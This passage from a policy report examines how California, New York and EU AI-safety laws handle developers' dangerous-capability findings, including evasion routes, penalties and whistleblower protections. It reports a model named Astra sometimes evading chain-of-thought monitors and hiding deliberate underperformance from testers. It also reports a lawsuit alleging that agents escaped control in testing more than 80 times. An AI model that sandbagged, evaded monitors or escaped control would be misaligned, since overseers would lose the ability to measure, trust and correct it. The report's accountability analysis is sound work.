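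It is stronger on the other risks, because OpenAI's transparency report must summarise the results of its assessments. If OpenAI placed Astra in a tier for loss of control, that placement was a result, and omitting it would be hard to justify. If OpenAI did not place Astra in a tier, it would have to explain why doing so was not appropriate or practicable. It could point out that it describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. OpenAI could not give that explanation for cyber offence, where the Preparedness assessment had already measured almost the same abilities.

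OpenAI also treats its transparency report under California law as the same thing as the Model Report it owes the EU's AI Office. The Code of Practice requires tiers for all four of its specified risks, including manipulation, so the AI Office's version may well contain tiers that the public has not seen. California could then ask why the summary under its law omits them. If the AI Office's version omits them too, OpenAI may not be complying with the Code.

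The public probably lost little information because of the missing cyber tier, since a reader who knows that Astra is Critical can infer that it is at or near Tier 3. But formally assigning Tier 3 would have required OpenAI to write a higher tier, because the published framework stops at Tier 3 and the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached.

The omission of the loss-of-control tier is more serious. A model reaches Tier 2 if it can do complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can "reliably evade detection", including by monitors that read its chain of thought. OpenAI's own results show Astra evading monitors "sometimes", which is less than reliably, but also hiding deliberate underperformance from testers, which comes closer to the threshold. OpenAI could reasonably have decided either way. It published the evidence without publishing a decision,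 so nobody outside can tell whether it found that Astra had crossed a threshold, or whether it considered the question at all.

### What regulators have done

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is the only official who can seek penalties under SB 53. In February he told Reuters that his office was strengthening its expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta* that by the end of September Bonta's team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic.

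California Attorney General Bonta's formal action has been against OpenAI and centred on cyberattacks. He announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with Californian law more broadly. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information.

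On 16 November California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance statute. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming that it tested its models under strict control, when it had ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. It also alleges, under the nuisance statute, that unsafe testing endangered the public.

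California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK reported on them.

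Neither the Associated Press's account of the suit nor CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* mentions SB 53 or the Midas Project's complaints. A breach of SB 53 could still become relevant, since the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices and the state might argue that a developer's violation of its own framework is one. But the reports describe no penalty for failing to act on a threshold finding or to publish one.

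OpenAI's knowledge of what its models could do is nevertheless central to the state's case. The state argues in its complaint that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. A developer's findings may therefore help prove that it was careless, even in a case that is not about those findings.

Other states have put pressure on OpenAI too. On 4 August, a group of Republican attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird wrote to tell the company to preserve its records, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its testing environment was secure and isolated. Florida's Attorney General has asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing work on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's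 *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force, and the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information only in August.

### How much these cases prove

The practice of publishing findings began before the duties in either the EU or California applied. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT agent, a model it released in July 2025, as High in biology. At most, this evidence shows that the laws have not stopped companies from publishing unwelcome conclusions. But they did give the Midas Project a statute to cite when it thought OpenAI had broken a promise.

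Companies also have commercial reasons to publish some findings. According to Nolan, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex while trying to regain the lead in AI programming, and customers can take a High rating in cybersecurity as a sign that a model is very good with code. This motive is less plausible for biological weapons, since few customers want a model for that. Anthropic's decision to treat CB-1 as reached is therefore harder to dismiss as advertising, though it may have required little extra from the company if the safeguards were already in place.

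OpenAI's findings led it to delay full access to GPT-5.3-Codex through its programming interface and to pay for monitoring of Astra's use of tools. A company interested only in publicity could have announced an impressive model without restricting it. But the findings did not prevent either release, because OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable in both cases.

The published record also cannot show how many findings a company has withheld. If a developer made ten findings and disclosed eight, the public would see eight disclosures that looked candid. A concealed finding would most likely appear as a below-threshold conclusion or not appear at all. Evidence of candour is therefore weaker where companies reported no crossing, such as CB-2, or no conclusion, such as Astra's loss-of-control tier, though this does not mean that either company hid anything.

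The lawsuit gives some idea of how much a company may know beyond what its system cards disclose. According to the complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK, OpenAI had counted more than 80 times in testing when its agents escaped its control, and had disclosed that number to the Attorney General's office. These were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and none was necessarily a threshold finding. The office says it still doesn't know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and shared information.

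## How can a developer avoid the duties without making a false statement?

A developer can avoid many of the duties that follow a threshold finding because it controls most of the steps that lead to one. It sets the threshold and can revise it, chooses when and how to test, words the conclusion and decides whether to release the model. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer can do all of this without lying or hiding anything. It may also have good reasons. For example, a developer might raise a threshold because it has learned that the old one was too low, so raising it doesn't prove that the developer wanted to escape a duty.

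### Setting the threshold high or leaving it vague

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe how it defines its thresholds, but sets no minimum. Suppose two companies each find that their model raises novices' scores on a planning exercise by 15 percentage points. If one has set its threshold at 10 points and the other at 25, only the first has found that its model crosses its threshold. The second can truthfully report that its model is below the threshold, and it does not have to apply the safeguards that depend on crossing it. New York requires detail, which makes a vague threshold harder to defend, but a company can still set a very high threshold and describe it in detail.

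If a threshold is vague, a company can see its test results before deciding what the threshold means. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), for example, a model reaches the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use them. The policy gives no number for significant help, so a reader can't tell whether a 15-point gain would count.

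Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, also criticized SB 53 as vague, but he was worried about the burden on companies that would not know what to disclose. While the bill was pending, he called it "untethered to measurable standards", according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025).

The EU Code leaves developers less room to avoid the duties, because its tiers must be measurable and signatories must justify them to the AI Office. Anyone else can compare the published frameworks to see whether each company considers help to a novice or to an expert team, how much help counts, and how much damage the weapon must be able to do.

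### Revising the framework as a model gets close

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute doesn't define "material", and nobody has to approve the change or find the justification convincing. New York has a similar rule, which the State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes as covering "any changes".

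The 30 days run from the change, so a company might release a model before it publishes the weaker framework. Suppose the San Francisco company in the invented case decides on 14 May 2027 to drop its promise that an outside team will test its safeguards, and releases the model on 1 June. It has until 13 June to publish the change. The Attorney General could argue that the company had to comply with the published framework until it published the new one, but the statute doesn't settle the point. The transparency report would still be due on 1 June, and a careful reader might notice that it mentioned no outside test.

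Raising the biology threshold in May would help the company less than raising it in February, before the study ended. The company made its finding on 1 March under the framework then in force, so the result arguably still belongs in the transparency report.

Under the EU Code, the AI Office would receive the May change by 21 May, with a log explaining how and why the company made it. The Code also requires signatories to reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, and to record each time they failed to follow them and why.

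An outsider can detect a revision by comparing saved copies. Anthropic posts its old versions and, for several updates, a copy with the changes marked, though SB 53 requires neither.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026

When Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it promised to apply stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain capability level. It described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if they did not.

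Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned some stronger safeguards it had planned into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic now promises to delay highly capable models in only two situations. If it is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead. If all rivals with models that capable can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

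Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. It had found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic added that it could not meet some of the strictest security standards alone. In the policy, it argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

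Williams and Freund report that another of Anthropic's justifications was that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold. Declaring it would have brought very costly safeguards or even a pause.

After Anthropic rewrote its commitment, critics feared it would become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and some said they no longer trusted its promises. Williams and Freund share the first concern, but point out that the old commitment let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent ones. They think Anthropic let the commitment look more binding than it was, and they would rather the company be honest about its constraints than make a promise it would not keep. After some initial doubts, they came to view the rewrite more positively, partly because it introduced regular Risk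 Reports, in which Anthropic explains why it decided to proceed.

Anthropic also changed what counts as crossing its most demanding thresholds, and changed them again later in the year.

| Threshold | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Fully automates the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic; a higher threshold covered dramatic acceleration | Could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |
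| Advanced chemical and biological weapons | Substantially helps the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | Significantly helps, for example, an expert-backed team make a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19 | Lets a well-resourced team do without a world-leading specialist in making a weapon at least about as destructive as COVID-19 |

The February rewrite removed the lower of the two thresholds for AI research. Under the old policy, crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said in its log of policy updates that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult".

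The timing fits both a wish to avoid a finding and Anthropic's explanation that it could no longer measure the threshold well. Anthropic disclosed the difficulty itself, published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, and added a sabotage threshold in Version 3.0. The public evidence doesn't show which motive mattered more, if either did.

The weapons threshold is harder to compare. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lowers the amount of destruction required but probably raises the amount of help. Anthropic revised the threshold on 26 May, shortly before it launched Claude Mythos 5 and concluded that the model was below the new threshold. It stated that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups, which sounds close to the February wording. But the statement doesn't specify how destructive the weapons could be, so an outsider can't tell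 whether the model would have crossed the earlier threshold.

These changes may not have triggered California's 30-day rule. Anthropic calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says that separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework, address SB 53. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has more than one framework, so anyone checking whether a legal promise has become weaker needs to look at the one that addresses the law.

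### Testing late, narrowly or with weak elicitation

In California and New York, a company can postpone a finding by postponing the test, unless its framework sets the test's timing. A company that has promised a biology assessment "before deployment" could start one a week before release. That leaves time for benchmarks but not for an uplift study, so the company may have to decide on weak evidence. It can also narrow the test, for example by covering viruses but not toxins, or by leaving out the laboratory software that customers will connect to the model.

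A developer can use weak elicitation to get accurate scores that fall below a threshold. Suppose a company sets its threshold at solving half of a set of hacking tasks, and its model has a 20 per cent chance of solving each task on any one attempt. With one attempt per task, the model will solve about 20 per cent of them. With ten independent attempts per task, it will solve about 89 per cent at least once. If the framework doesn't fix the number of attempts, the company can truthfully report the lower score and conclude that the model is below the threshold.

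The EU Code prevents signatories from doing most of this. They must meet the timing and elicitation standards described earlier, and give the model tools equivalent to those its users are likely to have. Samwald and colleagues also expect testers to have relevant expertise, such as a doctorate or three years' work in the field. A company could still test poorly, but it would have to describe how it tested in its Model Report.

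Anthropic's record shows that a developer can test its models weakly without trying to mislead anyone. In an October 2024 review, the company admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best. It had also finished one round of evaluations three days late, partly because its teams were improving how they drew out the model's capabilities. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

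Outsiders know about those gaps because Anthropic disclosed them. When a developer doesn't disclose such gaps, outsiders can check whether its system card gives the number of attempts, says whether the company tested a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and dates the tests. A much higher score from an independent tester on the same model would also be a warning, though the tester might have used a better method that wasn't available before the release.

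### Accepting safeguards without conceding the capability

A company can also apply a precautionary classification without deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold. Neither state requires a yes-or-no answer, so the company can truthfully report that its assessment is unfinished.

A precautionary classification changes the company's duties only if its framework treats a possible threshold crossing differently from a confirmed one. Suppose a framework requires a misuse filter for any model that *might* have crossed the biology threshold, but limits on internal access only after the company *concludes* that the model has crossed it. By classifying the model as a precaution, the company can release it with the filter and leave internal access unchanged. The company also avoids a written admission that it knew the model was dangerous, which a plaintiff could quote.

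The EU Code reduces the benefit, because a signatory must finish its assessment and allow for uncertainty before it accepts the risk. But the Code also requires a signatory to have a tier that its model hasn't reached. Under that wording, a company that only assumes its model has reached the top tier might argue that it does not yet need a higher one. The AI Office could reply that a company relying on that assumption should accept all its consequences.

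Precautionary classifications can do a lot of good. Anthropic applied its stronger biological safeguards in May 2025, and would have left users without them for months if it had waited for firm evidence. But it has acknowledged that, because it was uncertain, it had only a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act.

A precautionary classification starts to look like avoidance when a company repeats it for several models without saying what evidence would settle whether they have the dangerous capability. An outsider can also compare the safeguards the company has applied with those its framework requires after a firm finding.

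### Keeping the model inside the company

A company that never deploys a model does not have to publish a transparency report on it in either state. It can still earn money by having its staff use the model to write software or design drugs and selling only the results, which does not obviously make the model available to a third party. Use by a sister company is less clear, since SB 53 defines "affiliate" but doesn't specify whether an affiliate counts as a third party.

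The company still has to follow its framework, report critical safety incidents and send the states its internal-use summaries. These duties don't inform the public, and as the invented case showed, a biology finding may not appear in the summaries.

The EU Code goes further, since a signatory may use a model internally only if it judges the risk acceptable. If it later puts the model on the market, it must tell the AI Office in its Model Report how it has already used the model, including to develop or test other models.

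Anthropic has promised more than the law requires. Under Version 3.0, if it determines that an internal model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models, it will publish a discussion of that model within 30 days. This applies at least to any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic still decides whether a model qualifies, but the promise suggests that public reporting on unreleased models is workable.

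Outsiders have few other ways to learn that an internal model exists. A company may reveal one by publishing research that its released models could not have done, or an employee may disclose it.

### Using the EU Code's "similarly safe" exception

A signatory to the EU Code can skip some duties if its model is similar to, or safer than, a *safe reference model*. The reference model must either have gone on the market before the Code's Safety and Security chapter came out in July 2025, or have been through the full assessment, with its risks judged acceptable and its Model Report delivered to the AI Office. The signatory must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

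The new model must then meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the model to cause harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant, state-of-the-art lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no difference between the models, and has no other reasonable grounds, that would suggest a material increase in risk.

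If the model qualifies, the company can skip the outside evaluations described earlier, both before and after release, and need not publish a summary of its Model Report. It still has to give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the exception applies.

The benchmark condition is weak when both models score near the top. If each answers 97 per cent of the questions correctly, the benchmark can't show that the new model would be much more useful in a laboratory. Anthropic's experience with quick biology tests suggests this is a practical problem. The other conditions help because a company could not ignore an uplift study that showed a large increase, but a company that had not run such a study would find the exception easier to claim.

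Small increases could also add up. If each of the five models after the original reference model scored two points higher than the one before, the fifth would be ten points above the reference. The Code does not expressly require comparison with the original model. But the AI Office could object that a model that skipped part of the process cannot serve as the next reference, because a reference model must have completed the full assessment.

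The public may see only that no summary or outside evaluation has appeared, while the AI Office can examine the company's reasons. The states have no equivalent exception, but a company might avoid a new transparency report by calling a significant upgrade a minor update.

### Who should write the thresholds?

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026), which Senator Gounardes introduced on 15 May, would let the state help decide what frameworks must contain. It would require the Department of Financial Services office that runs the RAISE Act to adopt minimum standards by 1 July 2028. The standards would have to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would consult developers, academics, civil society groups and the Attorney General, and review the rules every year.

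The bill was in the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee in early June, and its progress since then is unclear. If it does not pass before the 2025–2026 session ends, a legislator will have to introduce it again.

The office can already make rules under the RAISE Act, but S10456 would require it to set standards for the frameworks themselves. The bill lets the office decide what those standards contain, which might include measurable thresholds or a minimum level of elicitation.

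One argument for letting developers write their own thresholds is that the science is uncertain. Ziosi and colleagues write that policymakers may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait. Evidence from companies' own methods could help governments write better rules later. Anthropic's experience offers some support, because it changed a requirement that a legislature might have taken years to correct. It had specified that testers should use 1 per cent of a model's training compute for elicitation, then replaced this with a more general requirement because specific methods could become outdated.

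The company that sets a threshold also takes on the duties that come with crossing it. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It thinks the best long-term answer is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

Developers' expertise is a strong reason to let them design the tests, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much risk other people should bear. Minimum standards could leave companies free to improve their methods while preventing them from setting a threshold so high that no model would reach it. New York's office would need enough expertise to set these standards, and by July 2028 its first ones might already be outdated. The bill would also leave the definition of deployment unchanged, so a company could still avoid publishing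 a transparency report on a model by keeping it internal.

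## What does a developer risk by concealing a finding?

If a developer makes a threshold finding and then denies or hides it, an attorney general can seek penalties in California and, from January 2027, in New York. The European Commission can demand the underlying records and impose much larger fines. Investors and injured people may also sue under older laws, and those claims could cost the company more than any of the fines. A developer that never makes a threshold finding, or never has to publish one, can stay within the law.

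### The ban on misleading statements

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such statements about how they implement their frameworks or whether they comply with them. New York's RAISE Act uses the same wording.

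The ban seems to cover blog posts, interviews, testimony to legislators and the confidential internal-use summaries, as well as transparency reports, because neither statute limits it to published documents or to a particular audience.

Which ban applies can depend on what the false statement is about. If a company falsely denied that its model could help human hackers, the first ban might not apply, because that ability seems to fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. But if the company falsely said it had tested for that ability under its framework and found the model below the threshold, the second ban would apply, because that is a false statement about implementing the framework.

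Neither state defines "materially". In securities cases, American courts ask whether a reasonable investor would probably consider the fact important, and a court could adapt that test to a regulator or member of the public. A finding that a model has reached a threshold should easily meet the test, since the company chose the threshold as the point where it needs stronger safeguards. A small error in a score far below the threshold probably would not meet it.

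### When silence misleads

A company that says nothing about a model has made no statement, so the ban does not apply. Once it makes a statement, leaving out the finding can mislead people. Suppose the San Francisco company in the invented case published one of these sentences on 1 June 2027, three months after its study showed the model crossing the biology threshold.

| What the company publishes | Is it misleading? |
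|---|---|
| "The model did not reach our biology threshold." | Yes, because it is false |
| "We tested the model for biological risk and found no reason to delay release." | Probably, because readers would assume that the model had stayed below the threshold |
| "We are applying safeguards as a precaution while we finish our assessment." | Yes, because the company finished its assessment in March |
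| "The model reached our biology threshold. We have withheld the test details for public safety." | Probably not, if publishing the details really would help an attacker |

Leaving a result out of a required document can be a separate violation. Both states penalise a large developer that fails to publish or transmit a "compliant document", and a transparency report that omits assessment results does not comply, even if everything in it is true. The attorney general would not have to show that the report misled anyone.

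A true statement can also become false later. If the company's website said in February that none of its models had reached the biology threshold, that statement became false on 1 March. The statutes forbid *making* a misleading statement, so it is unclear whether the company would violate them by leaving the page online. It would have a much weaker argument if it repeated the claim to a legislative committee in April.

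### Good faith and the written record

Both states exempt a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believes a model is safe but has refused to read the test results may be acting in good faith but not reasonably. An executive who believes a statement is false is not acting in good faith, even if an outsider could have defended it on the available evidence.

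A written finding makes both conditions harder to meet. If the executives who approved the June denial had received the March finding, the company could hardly claim good faith. If they had not received it, they may have been sincere, but the attorney general could ask why they published a safety conclusion without consulting the team that ran the study. The statutes do not specify whose good faith counts when one employee knows the result and another writes the statement.

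Written disagreement is less damaging. Suppose six scientists review the study and one concludes that the model has crossed the threshold. The other five think the result is unreliable because the control group was unusually weak, and they record their reasons. If the company reports that the model is below the threshold, those reasons support its defence. They would support it much less if the five had changed their minds after the head of product complained about the release date.

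The exception applies only to the ban on misleading statements. A company that accidentally leaves a result out of its transparency report cannot rely on the exception if the attorney general sues over the incomplete report. The penalty might be lower, though, because the omission was accidental.

A company might ask its lawyers to commission the study, hoping to keep the results confidential. American law generally protects communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts. A court could therefore still order the company to hand over the scores, and the company would still have to report the results of any assessment it ran under its framework.

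### Penalties in California and New York

The attorney general of California or New York can seek a civil penalty from a large frontier developer for a misleading statement, a missing or non-compliant document, an unreported incident or a breach of its own framework. The maximum in California is $1 million per violation. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both states the amount depends on how severe the violation is.

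New York's maximum penalties were originally much higher. According to Morrison Foerster, legislators cut them from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Smaller frontier developers also must not mislead people about catastrophic risk, but neither statute penalizes them for doing so. The penalties apply to the developer, and there is no separate fine for executives who approved a false statement.

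The statutes do not explain how to count violations. If a company makes the same false claim in a system card, a press release and an internal-use summary, an attorney general might count three violations, for a maximum penalty of $3 million in California and $7 million in New York. The company would argue that repeating one false claim is a single violation.

New York's DIGIT office can separately impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for false information in a developer's disclosure statement, but the statement contains no test results.

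Both legislatures preserved remedies under other laws. California's attorney general can therefore also use the state's Unfair Competition Law, as he has against OpenAI, and ask a court to order changes that SB 53 does not provide for. New York's RAISE Act bars private lawsuits over violations. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalty, but that law has no equally broad bar on private lawsuits.

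### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission acts through the AI Office and can start by asking for records.

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documentation that a provider must draw up under the Act, and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the request's purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for a misleading answer. A company may let its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible if their answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

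If the records are not enough to assess compliance, the AI Office can test the model itself after consulting the European AI Board, which represents the member states. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can also test the model to investigate systemic risks across the EU, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to run the tests.

The rules on access are unusually strong. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators get the same access as the company's own employees, including to the model's weights and the systems that run it. The European Commission can also require the company to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did.

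Evaluators could therefore repeat the biology study on a version of the model that does not refuse questions, without showing the company their prompts. If they measured an uplift of 15 percentage points and the Model Report gave 8, the company would have to explain the difference. Better elicitation might account for it, but the company would find it much harder to explain a March report that already gave the figure as 15.

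Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can also act on what it learns by asking a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may ask for extra safeguards if its own evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, it needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

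### European fines

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a maximum fine of 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a company for infringing the Act, ignoring a request for records, supplying misleading information, refusing evaluators access or failing to carry out a requested measure.

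The Commission can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent infringement, but carelessly leaving a finding out of its answer can be enough. The Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted and what the company promised under the Code of Practice. The company can respond before the Commission decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

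It is less clear whether the Commission can fine a company for a false Model Report alone if it never asked for the report. Article 101 mentions misleading information in the same clause as formal requests, so a company could argue that the clause covers only its answers to those requests. The Commission could reply that a false report also shows a failure to assess or mitigate systemic risk under Article 55. It could also formally request the report, and the company would then have to correct it or risk a fine for repeating the false information.

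The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. If a company submitted misleading information on 1 June 2027 and did nothing further, the Commission would have until June 2032. A formal request for information restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed because of misleading information.

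### What hiding the finding could cost in the invented case

Suppose the San Francisco company's executives read the March finding and decide to hide it. To avoid drawing attention to it, they skip the security measures that the framework required by 31 March. They release the model on 1 June with a transparency report, and claim both there and in the Model Report that the model stayed below the biology threshold.

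| Possible violation | California maximum | New York maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping the promised security measures | $1 million | $1 million |
| Leaving the real result out of the transparency report | $1 million | $3 million |
| Falsely stating that the model stayed below the threshold | $1 million | $3 million |
| Total | $3 million | $7 million |

A court might treat the omission and the false statement as one violation, which would reduce the totals to $2 million and $4 million. If the company also broke its promise to have safeguards tested before release, that would add to the totals.

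The company's group revenue was $4 billion in 2026, so the two states' combined maximum of $10 million is 0.25 per cent of that. The maximum European fine would be $120 million on the same revenue. The actual amounts could be far lower.

### Employees who report a hidden finding in California

Many people may know about a threshold finding, because an uplift study needs biologists, software engineers, people to supervise volunteers and managers to review the results. If 30 people knew and each had an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting the concealment in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be about 45 per cent. This is only a rough illustration, because real employees influence one another and some may assume that the company has already told the authorities.

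SB 53 protects *covered employees*, who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A scientist who runs biology tests should qualify, because these incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk. A marketing employee who notices that the system card contradicts an internal report probably would not.

A covered employee may take information to:

- the state's Attorney General;
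- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

Journalists are not on the list. Nor is the Office of Emergency Services, even though it receives the internal-use summaries.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53's rules for frontier developers. Concealment usually fits the second ground better, because the employee needs evidence of a misleading report rather than of a model that will probably hurt someone. If the developer has lawfully kept quiet about an unreleased model, the employee may have to show the danger.

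AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends protecting reports of dangers to public safety, health and national security, whatever causes the danger. California's protection is narrower because the danger must come from a catastrophic risk as the statute defines it. An employee worried about a model that manipulates people on a large scale might have to rely on another law.

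LawAI argues that a law that protected employees only when they reported breaches of company policy could encourage companies to write weaker policies. SB 53 partly avoids this problem because employees can also report dangers that involve no breach of policy.

The rules on retaliation favour the employee. Suppose a company dismisses a tester three weeks after she reports it to the Attorney General. She must show that her report was probably a contributing factor, perhaps with a message in which her manager complained about it. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A redundancy plan written before she made the report would support its case.

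She can also ask for a temporary court order against the company before trial. The court must consider whether retaliation would discourage other employees from speaking up. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

A large developer must also let employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. It must update the employee who made a report every month on its investigation, and at least once a quarter it must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except any accused in a report. A director who received a report about a finding could hardly claim not to have known about it.

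California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, still protects other employees. The marketing employee could use it to report a suspected violation of SB 53 to the Attorney General, but she would have no right to the anonymous channel.

### Protection in New York and the EU

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. Earlier drafts had one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but legislators removed it along with a requirement for outside audits.

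Employees in New York can still rely on the state's general employment law, Section 740 of the Labor Law. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* describes it as covering serious and specific risks to public health or safety. It also protects employees who report suspected legal violations, and a misleading transparency report should count as one. But New York does not require AI developers to set up an anonymous channel or send regular updates.

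In the EU, people with a professional connection to a model provider can use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* to report violations anonymously to the AI Office in any EU language. They can attach documents and answer follow-up questions without revealing who they are. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office should report back on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

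Since 2 August 2026, the EU Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, according to eucrim. Under the directive, an employer that punishes someone who has made a protected report must generally prove that it had another justified reason. An employee in San Francisco could use the reporting tool but might struggle to enforce these rights against an American employer.

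The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. Its examples include surveying staff anonymously and not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities well-founded information about systemic risks. Because these are examples, a company that fails to follow one does not automatically break the Code, but retaliation would be strong evidence that its risk culture was unhealthy.

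### Auditors and other outsiders

An independent auditor can look for a hidden finding without waiting for an employee to report it. For a biology assessment, the auditor could compare the published conclusion with the test logs, the team's report and the minutes of the meeting where the release was approved. An auditor who saw only the framework and the system card might find nothing wrong.

Illinois will be the first of the three states to require audits. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect (METR, 2026). A developer concealing a finding would then usually have to withhold it from the auditor too, and more employees might have to take part in the concealment.

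SB 53 does not require frontier developers to submit to independent checks. California's two auditor laws of September 2026 could make the audits that companies commission more trustworthy. But the state was still recommending mandatory testing two months later, so the laws do not seem to have settled whether developers must submit to independent checks.

Businesses that build products on a model may also notice a problem. For example, a German company building a laboratory assistant might find that the model gives far more help with dangerous pathogens than its developer's published conclusion suggests. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets such a company complain if it thinks the developer has breached its duties.

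The European Commission's *Article 90* also allows a panel of scientific experts to alert the AI Office when they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when the Commission published *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

### Claims by investors

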